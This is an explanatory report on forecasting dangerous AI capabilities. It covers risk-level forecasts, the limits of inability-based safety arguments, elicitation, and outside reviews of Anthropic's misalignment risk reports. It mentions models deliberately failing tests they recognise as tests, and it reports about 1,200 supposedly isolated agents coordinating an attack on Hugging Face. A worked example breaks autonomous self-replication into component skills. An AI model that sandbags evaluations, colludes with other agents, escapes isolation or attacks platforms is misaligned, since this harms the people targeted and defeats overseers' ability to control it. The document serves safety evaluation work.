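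The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models during 2025.

| Risk area | Change in question | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI dropped the category |

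The Brier score is a standard way to grade such probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. The three questions with an outcome give

(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3 ≈ 0.26.

Answering 50% on every question would have scored 0.25, slightly better than the median forecast. Three questions are far too few to judge skill, but forecasters again expected too little.

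Most of the forecasting error came from the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model met OpenAI's definition of "high" risk if it could either help an expert develop a novel threat or give meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Many respondents argued that novel threats would be hard for a model to develop, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they gave too little weight to the help a model could give a beginner, and GPT-5.2 seems to have met the second condition.

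A company assigns a risk level using its own judgment, under rules it can change, as the persuasion question shows. This makes a risk level a less stable forecasting target than a test score, though it may matter more because it can determine which safeguards the company uses.

### The argument from inability

If a model can't do serious harm, it is safe whatever its aims are. A company that argues this way usually relies on tests, and the argument has four steps:

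1. To cause a certain harm, an agent would need a certain ability.
2. Any agent with that ability would pass a certain test.
3. This agent fails the test.
4. The agent therefore lacks the ability and can't cause the harm.

The logic is valid, and it is practical because the evaluator doesn't need to know the model's goals. But the steps can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss, and computer-use benchmarks provide many examples.

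Even if a company correctly concludes that today's model is harmless, that is little evidence about next year's model. Agents reached the human baseline on OSWorld in about two years and passed 90% on Online-Mind2Web in about 11 months. Public scores also leave out models that companies use only internally. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR needed the cooperation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess agents working inside those companies.

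Evaluators could see early on that agents misclicked and repeated themselves, but they couldn't tell from the failures which problem developers would soon fix. In 2024, accurate clicking seemed to be the skill that agents lacked and nobody knew how to supply, but by 2026 the best agents rarely missed. Other weaknesses lasted longer. METR's agents of 2023 often got stuck in repetitive loops, and repeating a useless action was still the most common specific failure in the 2026 audit by Dong and colleagues.

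The second step assumes the evaluator has thought of every way to use the ability. Early environments tested whether agents could operate a page with the mouse. In OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 booked a hotel by sending the reservation directly to the site. An agent that couldn't click could have made the same booking, even though it would have failed a test of clicking. The survey respondents made a similar mistake when they considered novel threats but neglected help for beginners.

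The third step is weak if the evaluator hasn't drawn out the model's best performance. Researchers call this "elicitation", and it includes writing better instructions, supplying tools and allowing more time. The next table compares scores from the same underlying model.

| Model and benchmark | What changed | Lower score | Higher score | Growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on WebArena | The scaffold | 15.0% | 35.5% | 3.1 times |
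| o3 on OSWorld | Prepared tools added | 8.3% | 20.4% | 2.8 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 on OSWorld | 100 steps instead of 15 | 42.9% | 62.9% | 2.3 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 on OSWorld | The scaffold | 66.3% | 76.3% | 1.6 times |

Extra training can have a similar effect even when it has another purpose. Kinniment and colleagues found that the released version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless, completed a few more tasks than an early version. The early version also had less room for text in its prompt, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

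A failed test should reassure us only to the extent that a capable agent would have passed it. Let *q* be the evaluator's prior probability that an agent has the ability, and *m* the chance that a capable agent fails the test anyway. If agents without the ability always fail, the probability that an agent has it despite failing is

qm / (qm + 1 − q).

If an agent has a 20% prior probability of having a dangerous capability, failing a test that misses 5% of capable agents lowers that probability to about 1%. Failing a test that misses 60% of them lowers it only to 13%. A thousand more failures caused by the same bad scaffold wouldn't lower it further.

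An agent that fails all ten attempts at a task could still have a true success rate as high as 26% (the upper 95% confidence bound). Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. A 1% success rate is too low for office work but might be enough for an attacker, since an agent with that rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. This assumes that failed attempts have no consequences, which is less realistic for crimes where a failure would alert the victim.

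A model might also fail a test on purpose because it recognises that it is being tested. The early computer-use record doesn't help with this problem, because researchers had little reason to suspect those agents of failing deliberately.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The argument from inability is now part of how companies assess their strongest models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its assessment of misalignment (the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend) with eight claims. The first is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others concern the models' aims and the safeguards that would limit the damage, but *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside analysis, calls the inability claim the most important. One limitation Anthropic lists is that relevant capabilities could change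 suddenly with scale.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

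The favourable verdict therefore depends on the part of the case most likely to become outdated. Kinniment and colleagues, in METR's November 2026 update, found time horizons doubling every 3.6 months. On that trend, horizons would have grown by a factor of about 1.8 between mid-July and the publication of the October review. The risk did not necessarily grow by the same factor, but a reader in October could not assume that the inability seen in July still held.

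For their review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says the company's feedback changed none of the conclusions.

It has also become harder for METR to find the upper limit of what Anthropic's models can do. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, and METR said it would need more hard tasks to set an upper bound by testing alone. In 2023 the tests were hard enough that failing them was evidence of a model's limits, but by 2026 the strongest models passed too many of them, and METR had to rely partly on past trends and information from the company.

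METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate multi-week research projects. The model occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it focused on poorly chosen measures of success. METR was still reasoning from what the model seemed unable to do, but it relied on observed weaknesses and the background trend rather than a low score.

Outside reviewers have disagreed with Anthropic mostly about the strength of its evidence and less about the level of risk. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was "very low". For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR had access to a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic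 risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Why a high score doesn't prove danger

An agent may also score well on a related test but be unable to do a dangerous task. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, completed most of OSWorld's short tasks but failed most of the long ones in OSWorld 2.0.

An agent could score 82% on hacking competition puzzles and still be poor at most of the other skills a long criminal operation would require. Each puzzle has a known goal and a clear sign of success. A criminal operation would also involve choosing a target, coping with defenders who react, and deciding what to do when the plan fails.

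Agents perform best on work that a program can easily check. In its June progress report, METR (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark on which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. The agents could complete tasks that would take a person weeks, but they were significantly weaker on work where progress was hard to check. The same agent's performance can therefore vary widely depending on how quickly it finds out that it has made a mistake.

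Some harmful work also gives quick feedback. An agent can usually tell whether a password works, but it gets much less information about whether an investigator has noticed the login, or whether a new biological agent would behave as intended outside a laboratory. An evaluator should therefore ask how the agent would know it had succeeded at each part of a dangerous task, because a general label such as "hacking" covers parts that differ in this respect.

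Tests of one agent can also understate what a group can do. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated with one another, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). By coordinating, they reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

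Cotra, who helped investigate the incident, titled her account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She would not have foreseen it from OSWorld or METR's 2023 suite. The 2023 agents could delegate work to subagents but often left out essential information such as passwords. That weakness would have been a poor basis for predicting how large groups of agents would behave three years later.

### A worked forecast

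The following example shows how an evaluator could use this record. All of the test scores are invented. Suppose the question is when an agent will be able to keep copies of itself running for several weeks without human help. The evaluator divides this into three skills and tests each one separately:

| Skill | Current score | With better elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Renting and setting up servers | 65% | 85% |
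| Earning money online | 20% | 43% |
| Recovering from setbacks over several days | 8% | 21% |

The last column adds a margin because other people might get better results from the same model. It multiplies the odds of success by three, which is close to the largest gain in the elicitation table above. For the first skill, the odds rise from 0.65 / 0.35 = 1.86 to 5.57, which is a success rate of 85%. A fixed margin, such as 20 points, would be less sensible because it would more than triple the lowest score and push a score of 85% above 100%.

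Separate scores show where the uncertainty is. If the skills were independent, an agent would have all three in about 1% of attempts with the current scaffold (0.65 × 0.20 × 0.08) and in 7.5% with the better one. An agent that succeeds at one skill is probably more likely to succeed at the others, so the real figures could be higher, up to the score for the weakest skill (8% with the current scaffold and 21% with the better one). A single overall score of 1% would not have shown that agents were already good at renting servers.

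To get a range of dates, the evaluator needs a slow and a fast pace. The Cybench forecast provides a reasonable pair. Respondents expected the odds of success to triple in a year, and the odds actually grew about eightfold. If *o* is the current odds, *e* the elicitation margin and *g* the yearly growth in odds, the time in years until a skill reaches 50% is

t = −ln(e × o) / ln(g).

The slow case uses no elicitation margin and threefold growth. The fast case uses a margin of three and eightfold growth.

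| Skill | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Renting and setting up servers | Already above 50% | Already above 50% |
| Earning money online | 2 months | 15 months |
| Recovering from setbacks over several days | 8 months | 27 months |

All three skills are necessary, so the weakest one sets the range at 8 to 27 months. The midpoint is about a year and a half, but publishing only that date would be a mistake. If safeguards take a year to build, the company would finish them four months late in the 8-month case even if it started immediately. If it aimed to finish at the midpoint, it would be more than nine months late in that case.

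The two cases don't come with probabilities, so the evaluator has to supply them, for instance by giving an 80% chance to the range and 10% to each side. The evaluator should record them before the next model arrives, along with the exact version of the test, the number of attempts and the rules for tools. Otherwise people may argue about whether the forecast was right, as they did when XLANG Lab repaired OSWorld.

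The evaluator also needs a harder test before the current one saturates. In the fast case, the server score reaches 90% in about three months, after which it will measure little further progress. If a new test takes six months to build, work on it should, under these assumptions, have started more than three months ago, when the ordinary score was about 51%. A replacement can otherwise arrive late, as with OSWorld, whose successor was released only after the original was nearly saturated.

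The harder test should change the kind of work as well as its length. It could include a task that changes midway, or several agents that can communicate. The evaluator should also have people check a sample of both failed and successful attempts, in case the grader was wrong.

Testing every three months would be sensible in this example because, at the fast pace, the odds of success grow by about 70% between tests, so a result can quickly become outdated. A new scaffold or a jump in any one skill should prompt an earlier test.

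The example probably overstates progress in one respect. Developers work hard to raise their scores on OSWorld and coding benchmarks, but they may put much less effort into helping agents earn money unsupervised or keep running for weeks on rented servers. They may even train models to refuse such tasks. However, these tasks mostly require ordinary skills, so training an agent to recover from setbacks in a long software project may also help it recover from setbacks in general.

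Cotra (2026) raises a more serious objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that it is hard to put a confident limit on risk even over a few months, because nobody knows whether AI systems that improve AI research will suddenly produce far more capable ones. If they do, eightfold growth could be too low for the fast case, and no record of earlier benchmarks would reveal the right number. Cotra proposes that companies and outside investigators publish much more of their underlying evidence so that other scientists can form their own views. In the worked example, that would mean publishing the agent's attempts as well as its scores. An outsider could then notice that the agent failed to earn money because a website blocked it, and build a scaffold that gets past the block before the forecast depends on that failure.
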